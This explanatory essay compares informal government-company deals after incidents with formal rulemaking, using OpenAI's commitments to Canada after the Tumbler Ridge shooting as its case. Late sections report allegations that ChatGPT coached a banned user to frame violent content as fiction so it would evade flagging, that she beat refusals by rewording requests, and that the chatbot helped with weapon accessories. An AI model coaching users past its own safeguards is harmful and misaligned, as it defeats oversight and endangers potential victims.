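# Private deals between governments and AI companies after incidents, compared with formal rulemaking

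## What a post-incident deal is and how it differs from a rule

A post-incident deal is an arrangement in which a company, after a shooting, a crash, a chemical release or some other public harm that involves its product, promises a government that it will act differently, and the government accepts the promise, at least for the time being, instead of making a rule. Carmakers, chemical producers, railways and social media platforms have all made such deals, and so, in the 2020s, have the companies that build artificial intelligence. Most of the promises are informal assurances: the company gives them orally, by letter or in a signed pledge, and no court or regulator can enforce them as such. The alternative is formal rulemaking, in the sense of binding rules that a legislature or regulator makes in public, with published drafts, comment and penalties. (American administrative lawyers reserve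 the phrase for a rarer procedure with trial-like hearings. The wider sense is the one that matters here.)

Such deals tend to follow the same pattern. Something terrible happens, and the public learns that the company had a warning, or could have had one. People are angry, ministers call the company in, and within days it announces a set of promises. By the time anyone could check whether the company kept them, newspapers and ministers have usually stopped paying attention.

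Canada went through nearly all of this in February 2026. An attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and it emerged that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had shut down the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police. *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) reported on 23 February that Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, wanted an explanation. Despite the word "summons" in the title, a minister can only ask a company to attend, whereas a parliamentary committee can compel a witness. The two sides met the next day, and two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter of commitments. Attention has faded more slowly than usual. Around the end of November, Marc Miller, the minister behind an online safety bill, was still citing Tumbler Ridge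 to a committee of MPs, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### The range of instruments

Governments can hold a company to a commitment in several ways, ranging from a minister's account of a phone call to an act of Parliament. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The least familiar is the consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can punish a company for breaking.

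| Instrument | Who writes it | Who may comment | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral assurance | Nobody; each side gives its own account | Nobody | Nobody | Some embarrassment |
| Letter | The company | Nobody | The company | Embarrassment, and a minister's goodwill |
| Signed pledge | Officials and companies together | Whoever they invite | Usually each signatory, for itself | Much the same, with rivals watching |
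| Industry code with monitoring | A trade association | Members, sometimes outside advisers | The association or its auditor | Expulsion at most; occasionally legal liability |
| Consent decree | The company and government lawyers | In some cases, the public | The agency, the court, sometimes an appointed monitor | Fines, contempt of court |
| Regulation | A regulator or cabinet, with authority from a statute | As a rule, anyone | Inspectors | The penalties in the statute |
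| Statute | The legislature | Committee witnesses, and voters through their members | The regulator, prosecutors or private plaintiffs | Fines, lawsuits, sometimes prison |

An oral assurance is hard to quote. After speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Solomon said the company would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met its new standards to the RCMP, the federal police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson lists other steps but does not specifically confirm that one. A letter at least records the exact words. O'Leary's letter is public, so anyone can see that it contains no deadline, outside checker or penalty.

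An industry code is a form of self-regulation in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. A classic example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which grew out of a series of chemical disasters. Consumer Quarterly, a Canadian government periodical, called "voluntary" "something of a misnomer" for such codes, since most are responses to the threat of a new law, a boycott or a trade sanction. A 1998 leaflet from Industry Canada, then the federal industry department, warned that failing to follow a code can lead to regulatory or civil liability, and that a code that restrains competition may break the Competition Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public promise as a deceptive practice, but it must then prove deception, which is different from enforcing the promise, and harder.

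Facebook, now Meta, made a more binding deal after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. It agreed to carry out a privacy review of every new product and service, run a data security programme and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. A federal judge approved the settlement in 2020. Its terms were negotiated, as a letter's are, and the only difference is that the company would have to answer to a judge if it broke them. The public has a say in some American decrees, including antitrust settlements, but not in many others.

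The ranking is rough because these instruments differ in both whom they bind and how tightly. A consent decree binds one company tightly but doesn't bind its competitors. A statute that tells everybody to act "responsibly" may not bind anyone very much until regulations specify what that word requires.

### How a rule is made

In the United States most binding rules come from agencies rather than directly from Congress. Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists concerns arising from accidents among the ordinary reasons for starting one. The steps are these:

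1. The agency finds its authority. Congress must already have given it power over the subject, and it may not go further than that power allows.
2. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasoning, its main data, its legal basis and usually the full text. The White House budget office reviews significant proposals first.
3. Anyone may comment, typically for 30 to 60 days and for 180 or more on complex subjects. This is not a vote. The agency may not choose the side with more letters, and must decide on the evidence in the record.
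4. It publishes the final rule with reasons, answering the major criticisms and explaining why it rejected the alternatives. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major one.
5. Congress can void the rule, and people or companies that it harms can sue. A court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped the procedure or acted arbitrarily.

An agency with "good cause", which includes emergencies that threaten public health and safety, can issue an interim rule that binds immediately and take comments afterwards. It must explain why it did so.

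Canada's equivalent of American notice and comment takes place when cabinet or a regulator writes regulations under an existing act. The House of Commons' *Legislative Process* describes how a bill becomes an act. Justice department lawyers draft a government bill on cabinet's instructions, and first reading takes place without debate. At second reading, members debate and vote on the bill's principle. A committee then hears witnesses, reviews the text clause by clause and may amend it. The whole House can amend it again at report stage and votes on the final version at third reading. The Senate then follows much the same process. Both houses must pass identical text before the Governor General gives royal assent. An act can come into force on royal assent, on a date in its text, or only when cabinet orders it, as Barnes (2025) explains in *Executive Summary* for the Library of Parliament.

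Bill C-34, the online safety bill that Miller was defending, shows the pace of formal rulemaking. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). It would put a duty to act responsibly on AI chatbot companies and, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), set up crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. MPs debated it for three days in October, the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and in early December the bill was still awaiting amendments there. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, a critique aimed mainly at the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, law professor Geist (2026) counts dozens of key issues that the government would settle later by regulation. One MP replied in debate that covering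 everything would take a 1,500-page bill. Geist finds that implausible, and it probably is, but some delegation is normal. The delegation in C-34 means that regulations would still have to be drafted after royal assent.

### The case for speed and the case for bindingness

The obvious argument for a deal is speed. OpenAI's letter arrived just over two weeks after the shooting, while the bill took four months to reach Parliament and six months later was still not law. An American rule with the shortest usual comment period and the shortest usual delay before taking effect needs two months, not counting drafting, White House review and the reading of comments. A deal also draws on what the company knows. Legislators in February would have struggled to define when a chatbot company should report a user's conversations or account to the police (a police referral), whereas OpenAI's staff had been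 arguing over real cases. A company can also fix a badly designed promise in an afternoon.

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) makes a general defence of informal pressure. It concerns agencies that warn companies instead of regulating them, but the argument also applies to deals, in which a company makes promises in response to such pressure. Wu argues that when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, a rule fixes the law for years on poor information and invites years of litigation, while doing nothing gives up public oversight when it may matter most. A threat is a middle course between the two. Wu adds that informality is much harder to justify in mature, settled industries. By that test, there is a decent case for a deal over chatbots in 2026, but a weaker one for a deal over pickup trucks or railway tank cars.

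Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replies that an agency has options besides making a rule or doing nothing. If it lacks facts, it can open an inquiry, or begin a rulemaking and drop it later. In an emergency, it can use the good-cause exception to make a rule faster. Brito's best evidence is one of Wu's own examples. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", which were not a rule. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the matter without admitting wrongdoing. When the commission later tried to hold the cable company Comcast to similar principles, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that it had no jurisdiction.

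Brito is right about that, though the episode supports formal procedure less than it might seem to. The informal norm was shaping conduct six years before the commission put similar requirements through notice and comment in late 2010, and in 2014 the same appeals court struck down most of those too. The emergency shortcut also requires an agency with power over the subject. Canada had none for chatbots in February 2026, which is why Owen and Hayes (2026) pressed for immediate legislation in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Solomon and Miller dated the day of the OpenAI meeting. Where no regulator exists, a deal may be all that a minister can get that week. That is a reason to accept it, but the government can draft a bill at the same time. Whether the deal makes the bill less likely depends on how the two sides bargain.

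The same flexibility is also an argument for a binding rule. A company that can repair a promise in an afternoon can drop it just as quickly, and people outside may never know. An American agency that wants to weaken or revoke a rule has to go through notice and comment again and give reasons that a court can examine, so the rule tends to outlast the official who wanted it. A letter to a minister has no such protection when the minister leaves office. A rule also applies to every firm. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's commitments "cold comfort", and The Logic noted that he had already asked Ottawa for rules on when AI companies must contact police. Such rules would cover OpenAI's competitors, which had promised nothing in that letter.

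In *Governance by Consent in Health Policy?* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), which discusses American drug makers, insurers and hospitals, Wendy Netter Epstein argues that a company's consent, even when real, cannot replace public procedure, because patients and clinicians bear the results but took no part in the bargain. She also doubts that the consent is always real, since a government that threatens to cut off essential funding may leave a hospital no reasonable alternative. She proposes disclosing what the company committed to, what it got in return, whether either side could walk away, and what would have followed a refusal.

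How much of this bargaining stays hidden is hard to measure. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) tried to do so using the record of *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over US officials' pressure on social media companies. Of 92 contacts and events from 2021 in the trial court's decision, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and 23 were public announcements of some kind. Critics have disputed the court's account of the facts, and a suit about secret pressure will naturally turn up private messages, so the proportion should not be applied to other settings. Whatever the proportion, privacy lets officials obtain things that a legislature has refused. For example, after two American anti-piracy bills failed in Congress, large internet companies voluntarily adopted some of their provisions.

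The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation* argues that agreement with the regulated companies underlies nearly all regulation, so the choice of instrument is "not that consequential". Its examples include the Facebook settlement and US car safety standards, which look like commands but rest on prior understandings with the manufacturers. The argument is persuasive about where terms come from, since carmakers do help write car safety rules, but it explains much less about what happens when a company breaks them. A carmaker faces a recall or a fine for breaking a negotiated safety standard, but no formal penalty for breaking a negotiated letter.

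### Four questions to ask of any deal

If a deal differs from a rule mostly in what happens afterwards, it has to be judged by its record, and four questions cover most of that record.

The exact wording of a company's promise determines what can count as a breach, but press conferences and letters often describe the promise differently, as Solomon's and OpenAI's accounts did. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, a commitment OpenAI would clearly breach if it set up no such contacts. The letter also commits the company to "continue to strengthen" its referral protocol, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence would show that it had failed to do so.

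Verification means any way for someone other than the company to find out whether it kept its word, such as an inspector, an auditor, a court-appointed monitor, published figures or a crash-test laboratory. A company's own progress report counts only if outsiders can test its claims.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a company kept its promise, which is different from knowing that the company broke it. Timing also matters, since a company may do what it promised years late or only after a law required it.

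A deal can come before a statute, replace one, or forestall one, which means preventing, delaying or weakening a law by acting voluntarily first. It may also result from a legislative threat, a government's warning that it will make a law if the company does not act. Senator Dianne Feinstein made such a threat in 2017 when she told social media companies to "do something about it, or we will". A bill that dies after a deal might have died without one, and only the drafts, votes and lobbying around the bill can show whether the deal was the likely cause.

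## What OpenAI promised Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to explain a decision it made in June 2025. Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police, according to *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story. The leaders decided not to, though the company banned the account. OpenAI's policy was to call the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and a spokeswoman told the paper that these messages did not meet that standard. The company also said it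 weighs users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit can cause a family. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs now accuse the company's global affairs team of overruling its investigators, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who come back, but it failed to detect Van Rootselaar when she opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. The company found that account only after she had killed eight people and her name had become public. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

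Others besides OpenAI had warning signs about the shooter. Police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them, though they say she used other guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized against her will. Mother Jones (2026) describes this history and concludes that it is difficult to know whether a call in June would have prevented the killings.

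The day after the attack, OpenAI staff met as scheduled with a B.C. government representative to discuss opening a Canadian office, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The company began contacting the RCMP a day later. The public learned of the banned account only when the Journal reported it, about ten days after the shooting.

### The ministers' meeting and their threat

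Solomon attended the meeting on 24 February with Justice Minister Sean Fraser, Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree and Miller, whose department was drafting the online harms bill. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes Solomon's complaint that the company presented "no substantial new safety measures". Fraser then threatened legislation, saying that the ministers expected changes and that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) also quotes Fraser on the need to change how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent.

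Fraser's threat was weaker than his tone suggested, because the government was already drafting a privacy bill and an online harms bill but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required AI companies to monitor their products for misuse, but it died in Parliament before the 2025 election. Solomon told reporters that the shooting had not altered the government's approach to regulating AI, only that "the urgency has changed" (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Still, adding chatbots to a bill already being drafted is much easier than starting a new one, and C-34 eventually covered them.

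Ministers also had no existing reporting duty to invoke. Canadian privacy law allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm (Global News, *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?*, 2026). Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, told Global News that calling a company to Ottawa after the harm was "too little, too late". Taylor Owen, co-author of the February memo to Solomon and Miller, objected to using regulation as a threat. "Regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it," Owen said in Osman's *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026). Owen's point is good, although the threat did get a written answer from OpenAI within two days.

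### The four commitments in the letter

O'Leary's letter sets out the company's response under four headings. Much of the text describes what OpenAI had already done, so the letter promises less than it appears to. None of the four commitments has a deadline or an outside checker, so they differ mainly in how easily anyone could measure them.

O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria for referring cases to the police. The letter said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". OpenAI also committed to working with the Canadian government and experts to keep strengthening the criteria, including "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The transparency commitment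 comes closest to something measurable, but O'Leary did not specify what OpenAI would disclose or to whom, or promise reports at any set interval. The letter also does not give the government or the experts access to individual cases, so they could hardly check OpenAI's decisions.

Global News asked more than once when exactly the criteria had changed, and OpenAI did not answer. The date matters. If "several months ago" is accurate, the change came before the shooting, and OpenAI already had a test under which the June account belonged with the police. Apparently nobody had gone back to the cases that the company had closed under the old test. Nobody outside could test the statement that OpenAI would now report the account, either, because the company had not shown the conversations to the government or the public. (A California judge has since ordered their release on 8 December, apart from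 some material on weapons.)

**A point of contact with police.** At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement so that its referrals arrive quickly. This is the easiest of the four promises to check, since the police would know whether the contacts existed. It also has the least bearing on what went wrong, because a contact point only speeds up a referral once the company has decided to make it, and in June 2025 OpenAI decided against making one.

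OpenAI said it would "expand on" an earlier commitment to direct users in distress to help near them, such as a local helpline when it knows where the user is. O'Leary set no target, but anyone in Canada can roughly test the promise by writing to ChatGPT about being in distress and seeing which helpline comes up. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already announced localised help in the United States and Europe and a plan to extend it to other markets. The promise may well help people in distress, but a phone number probably would not have done much for Van Rootselaar, whom the police and the hospitals already knew.

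**Repeat violators.** OpenAI admits only one new failure in the letter, the second account, and does so under this heading. It committed to strengthening its detection of people who evade a ban, prioritizing the highest-risk offenders, and "periodically assessing" the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity. "Periodically" could mean weekly or every few years. O'Leary did not say how many banned users return or what share of them the company catches, so outsiders, who cannot see the accounts, have no baseline for measuring improvement. Stopping ban evasion is also difficult. A threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones about a recent case in which someone got round a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

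The letter leaves out the more than nine million people who use ChatGPT through business plans. OpenAI promises those customers that it will rarely look at their content. A person in the AI industry told Mother Jones that these accounts are "a total blind spot". One threat-assessment leader described half a dozen recent chatbot cases to the magazine, most of which involved a risk of violence at work.

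O'Leary ended by offering to help bring together local groups and industry to develop "best practices" on police referrals, but did not mention a law.

### What a more flexible threshold changes

Of everything in the letter, the new referral criteria most directly affect whether OpenAI would act differently next time. Under the rule OpenAI had published in August 2025, a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and if the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may" refer the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, is firmer, saying that the company will "notify" the police if conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". On paper, the harm no longer has to be "serious" or "physical", but it must still be imminent.

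The larger change is that OpenAI now accepts that a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and may still be about to hurt someone. Under the revised criteria, reviewers can infer the danger from other evidence.

In an invented case, a user spends five evenings writing stories in which the narrator shoots strangers in a public building. He never identifies the building or anyone in it, and he gives no date. Between stories he complains that former classmates humiliated him, and mentions that his uncle leaves a rifle in an unlocked cupboard. When the chatbot suggests making plans for the summer, he replies that he won't be around.

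If the criteria require a target, a means and a time, the reviewer has only the means, which is the rifle. The reviewer bans the account because the stories may break the usage rules, but doesn't call the police. As far as outsiders can tell, that is roughly what happened in June 2025. Under the flexible criteria, the reviewer can consider the rifle, the grievance and the remark about the summer together, conclude that something may happen soon, and call the police without knowing where or when. The remark about the summer would not have been enough alone, since OpenAI's stated policy in August 2025 was not to refer cases of self-harm to the police. Alongside the stories and the rifle, it also suggests a danger to others, because suicidal intent is common among mass shooters.

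Without the rifle and the remark, the case would involve only a man with a grudge who writes violent fiction, and a great many people fit that description. But reviewers cannot simply trust the label "fiction". According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present mass shooting scenarios as fictional to get around its safeguards.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack somebody. A strict test catches three of the ten and wrongly refers 30 other people, so the police get 33 reports, of which one in eleven is real. A flexible test catches seven and wrongly refers 700, so the police get 707 reports, of which about one in a hundred is real. The flexible test finds more than twice as many attackers, but it also reports 670 more people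 who were not going to attack anyone. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the figures needed to work out where OpenAI's real test falls.

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms", and that the police sometimes respond badly to the true ones. Geist, the law professor, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that chatbots are not significantly different. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots, unlike email, are built to be agreeable and persuasive. That distinction is fair, but it is a better argument for rules on what a chatbot may answer than for more reports to the police.

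The best argument for the flexible test is that OpenAI sees only the conversation. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the guns and the visits to the house, but only the company knew about the messages. A conversation that looks vague to an OpenAI reviewer may look very different to an officer who has visited the user's home. Police can ask for a user's data themselves, but they have to suspect the user first. Under its policy for such requests, OpenAI will disclose the data without a court order if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025).

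Flexibility also makes the company harder to check. An auditor with the logs can see whether a reviewer followed a rule that requires a target, a means and a time, but reviewers who are allowed to weigh everything can defend nearly any decision, including the one OpenAI made in June 2025. A looser test therefore needs outside checking more than a strict one, and the letter provided for none.

### Altman's call with Solomon

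On 27 February, Solomon said the letter lacked "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He also said he wanted to know how human reviewers reached their decisions and whether they took Canadian practice into account. He raised this with Altman in a video call on 4 March and then issued a statement, which Ernst quotes at length in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

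| Subject | Solomon's account of 4 March | In the February letter? | OpenAI's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the RCMP | Altman "has agreed" to it | Yes, with Canadian police in general | Already promised in writing |
| Sending people in distress to local services | Altman "has agreed" to it | Yes | Spoke of "country and community context" |
| Review of previously flagged cases | Altman "confirmed they are undertaking" it | No | Did not confirm it |
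| Canadian experts in the review of high-risk cases | OpenAI will "assess how" to include them | Only as advisers on the criteria | No specific confirmation |
| Report on systems for finding high-risk and repeat offenders | OpenAI "will" provide it | No | No specific confirmation |

The two items Altman had plainly "agreed" to were already in the letter, but the review of old cases was new. It was the most useful thing Solomon asked for, because it would show whether the old test had missed anyone else. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI would not comment on the request to Osman and did not confirm the review to BetaKit. It told Ernst, who publishes a local news site in Tumbler Ridge, only that it "remains committed to continuing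 this work". Altman may still have agreed to the review, and the company may have preferred not to say so publicly, perhaps because finding more missed cases would have been embarrassing. But the only public evidence for the promise is one side's account of a private call.

According to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Solomon said Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office to help evaluate future threats. In its written statement, OpenAI had committed only to assess how it would include them, and it could keep that promise by assessing the idea and rejecting it.

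Solomon proposed an outside checker, which the letter had not. He said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal government's research body on AI risks, to examine OpenAI's "model" and advise his office. Osman reported that the institute would assess the company's safety protocols, while BetaKit reported that it would examine the promised report. Testing the model would show how ChatGPT answers people who talk about violence, but not why OpenAI didn't call the police, a decision that came from its staff and their rules. In April, Solomon said the institute had obtained access to all of the protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). None of the March accounts gives a date for the report to the minister or indicates that the public would see it.

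### Altman's call with Eby

Eby and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, held a separate conference call with Altman and O'Leary on 5 March, and Eby received two promises. Altman would apologise to the town, working with the mayor on the wording to avoid causing residents more pain. OpenAI would also help the province draft recommendations to Ottawa for mandatory reporting. The company confirmed both promises to CTV News that evening, but Solomon had no such confirmation for the review of past cases. Altman kept the first promise in the spring with a letter to the community saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

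OpenAI's second promise, to help bring about a law that would bind it, was unusual for such a deal. Its letter to Solomon had offered only "best practices". The promise would also give OpenAI some influence over that law. According to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*, Eby said the aim was a standard that "would be effective and that could actually be implemented", and OpenAI would have its own view of what could be implemented. Eby may have found this acceptable because he wanted a national threshold, with clear consequences for any AI company that failed to report people who were planning violence, and he had no power to set one as a provincial premier.

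Eby said his staff had compared the reporting standards of similar companies operating in Canada and found OpenAI's the best. He still thought them insufficient because, if reporting is optional, "that option to not report could be taken again". When O'Leary's letter came out, Solomon intended to meet Google, Meta and Anthropic about their rules for calling the police but had not yet done so.

Larry Neufeld, the Conservative who represents Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, said the government was not focusing on the "root cause", according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. He blamed the failure of the province's mental health system and worried that attention was moving away from it. Neufeld had a partisan reason to criticize the government, but Premier Eby also acknowledged serious questions about that system and about the guns. A coroner's inquest, which B.C.'s chief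 coroner announced the same week, will consider the role of AI in the shootings.

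## What became of OpenAI's promises to Canada

Nine months after Altman's calls with Solomon and Eby, the promise that OpenAI has most clearly kept is the apology. Altman made it in April, as JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* notes, and he made it publicly, so anyone can confirm it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke any of its other promises, but that is weak evidence that it kept them, because outsiders can't tell whether it has kept most of them.

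| Promise | What the public knows in early December 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise to Tumbler Ridge | Altman did so in April | Yes |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Press reports in April still listed it as a promise | Unknown, though the police could say |
| Stronger referral criteria | OpenAI published firmer wording in April | The wording is public, the decisions are not |
| Transparency about reports to the police | OpenAI's transparency page has no count of them | No public sign of it, but there was no deadline |
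| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI says it has improved, without figures | Cannot be checked |
| Local helplines for people in distress | Anyone can try it, but OpenAI set no target | Can be checked only roughly |
| Report to Solomon on finding high-risk users | OpenAI owed it to the minister, not the public | Cannot be checked from outside |
| Review of previously flagged cases | Solomon says Altman confirmed it; OpenAI has not | Cannot be checked |
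| Canadian experts in high-risk reviews | OpenAI promised only to "assess how" | Cannot be checked |
| Help B.C. draft advice on mandatory reporting | The province is now suing OpenAI | Unknown |

### The missing number

In the letter, O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI could keep that promise most simply by publishing how many users it reports to the police each year.

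For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 "non-content" requests, 146 "content" requests and 28 emergency requests. These are requests that OpenAI received from police and other government agencies, not reports that it made to them. Its report for the second half of 2025 defines non-content requests as subpoenas for details such as a user's name or payment records, content requests as warrants for the conversations themselves, and emergency requests as urgent appeals when somebody's life may be at risk. In that half-year, OpenAI received 224, 75 and 10 of these respectively, and handed over data in one of the ten emergencies. The authorities are now asking about two to three times as often.

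None of this shows how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative. Some of its referrals may be hidden in the totals. If the company reports a user and the police come back with a warrant for the chats, the warrant counts as a content request, indistinguishable from a warrant in a fraud case that OpenAI had never heard of.

OpenAI is able to count the reports it sends out. The same page lists 126,597 reports in six months to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for material showing child sexual abuse. American law requires companies to make those reports. OpenAI publishes no figure for reports of violent users, which no law requires it to make.

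OpenAI probably hasn't broken the promise, since O'Leary worded it loosely and the company could reply that it has been transparent with ministers in private. The number of referrals would still have been useful. If OpenAI did review a year of flagged accounts, as Solomon says Altman confirmed, and found more people it should have reported, its referrals should have jumped in the spring of 2026.

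### The minister's own check

In April, Solomon announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to OpenAI's protocols. He said it was working on a report and that "we will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Almost eight months later, the institute does not seem to have published any findings. In July, its web page had a single blog post, on what people who test AI systems should disclose about their results, and nothing about OpenAI.

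Some of the silence may be justified. A report that set out exactly what trips OpenAI's filters would help people avoid them. The government had also said in March only that the institute would advise Solomon's office, which it may have done. But a summary without the thresholds would not help people avoid the filters. Without one, the public has to rely on the minister's assurances about OpenAI, even though the minister had been unwilling to rely on the company's own.

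Reading OpenAI's protocols would show the institute what its reviewers are supposed to do. But the argument over June 2025 is about how OpenAI's leaders applied a threshold to one account, against the advice of some of their staff. To judge that decision, or whether OpenAI's reviewers now decide differently, the institute would need case files, and Solomon did not mention any.

### What came out by other routes

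Most of what the public has learned since April came from a journalist and from the courts. On 24 September, Mother Jones published an article by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman had read "significant portions" of Van Rootselaar's chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of it. The Mother Jones article does not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press pointed out the same day, and OpenAI has declined to answer Follman's questions. The article's details, though specific, are therefore allegations.

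By Follman's account, Van Rootselaar used her second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's system had flagged her messages and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". It refused some requests, but she got past the refusals by repeating herself or changing a few words. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of past shootings. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version written for The Tyee, quotes the chatbot's advice to "just be clever about it". In late November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT had also helped with 3D-printed weapon accessories.

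One of Follman's unanswered questions, whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, bears directly on the promises. O'Leary admitted in the letter that the company had failed to recognise a banned user. But detecting violent messages is a separate task, and the filter that caught the June messages should have had a chance to catch the later ones, whoever wrote them. If it did flag them, someone at OpenAI may have reviewed her a second time and let her continue. If it did not, a few changes of wording were enough to evade it. Either would be a different failure from the one OpenAI admitted, and better detection of banned users would not fix it. O'Leary's assurance that the company would now report the June account does not help either, because OpenAI had caught that account.

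Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said the article shocked her. Three days earlier she had announced that the province was suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco and complained that the company had refused to give her government the shooter's chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's brief reply, which expressed sympathy and a wish to work with governments but did not mention the records. If OpenAI refused as Sharma says, that was unhelpful, but it broke no promise on the public record. The February letter offered cooperation with the police investigation, and OpenAI gave the police the second account. Neither O'Leary nor Altman had publicly offered the conversations to the province.

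The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent. It claims in its filing that reviewers recommended telling the RCMP, that managers overruled them, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these claims, and the last will be the hardest to prove, given how much the police already knew about the household. Officials say any money would go to the town, including for a new school.

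In September OpenAI tried to end the litigation by arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the victims' cases, because the police, hospitals, gun laws and schools involved are there, along with many of the witnesses. Sharma answered that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. The families added in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that B.C.'s rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with very little compensation.

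On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn anyone (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

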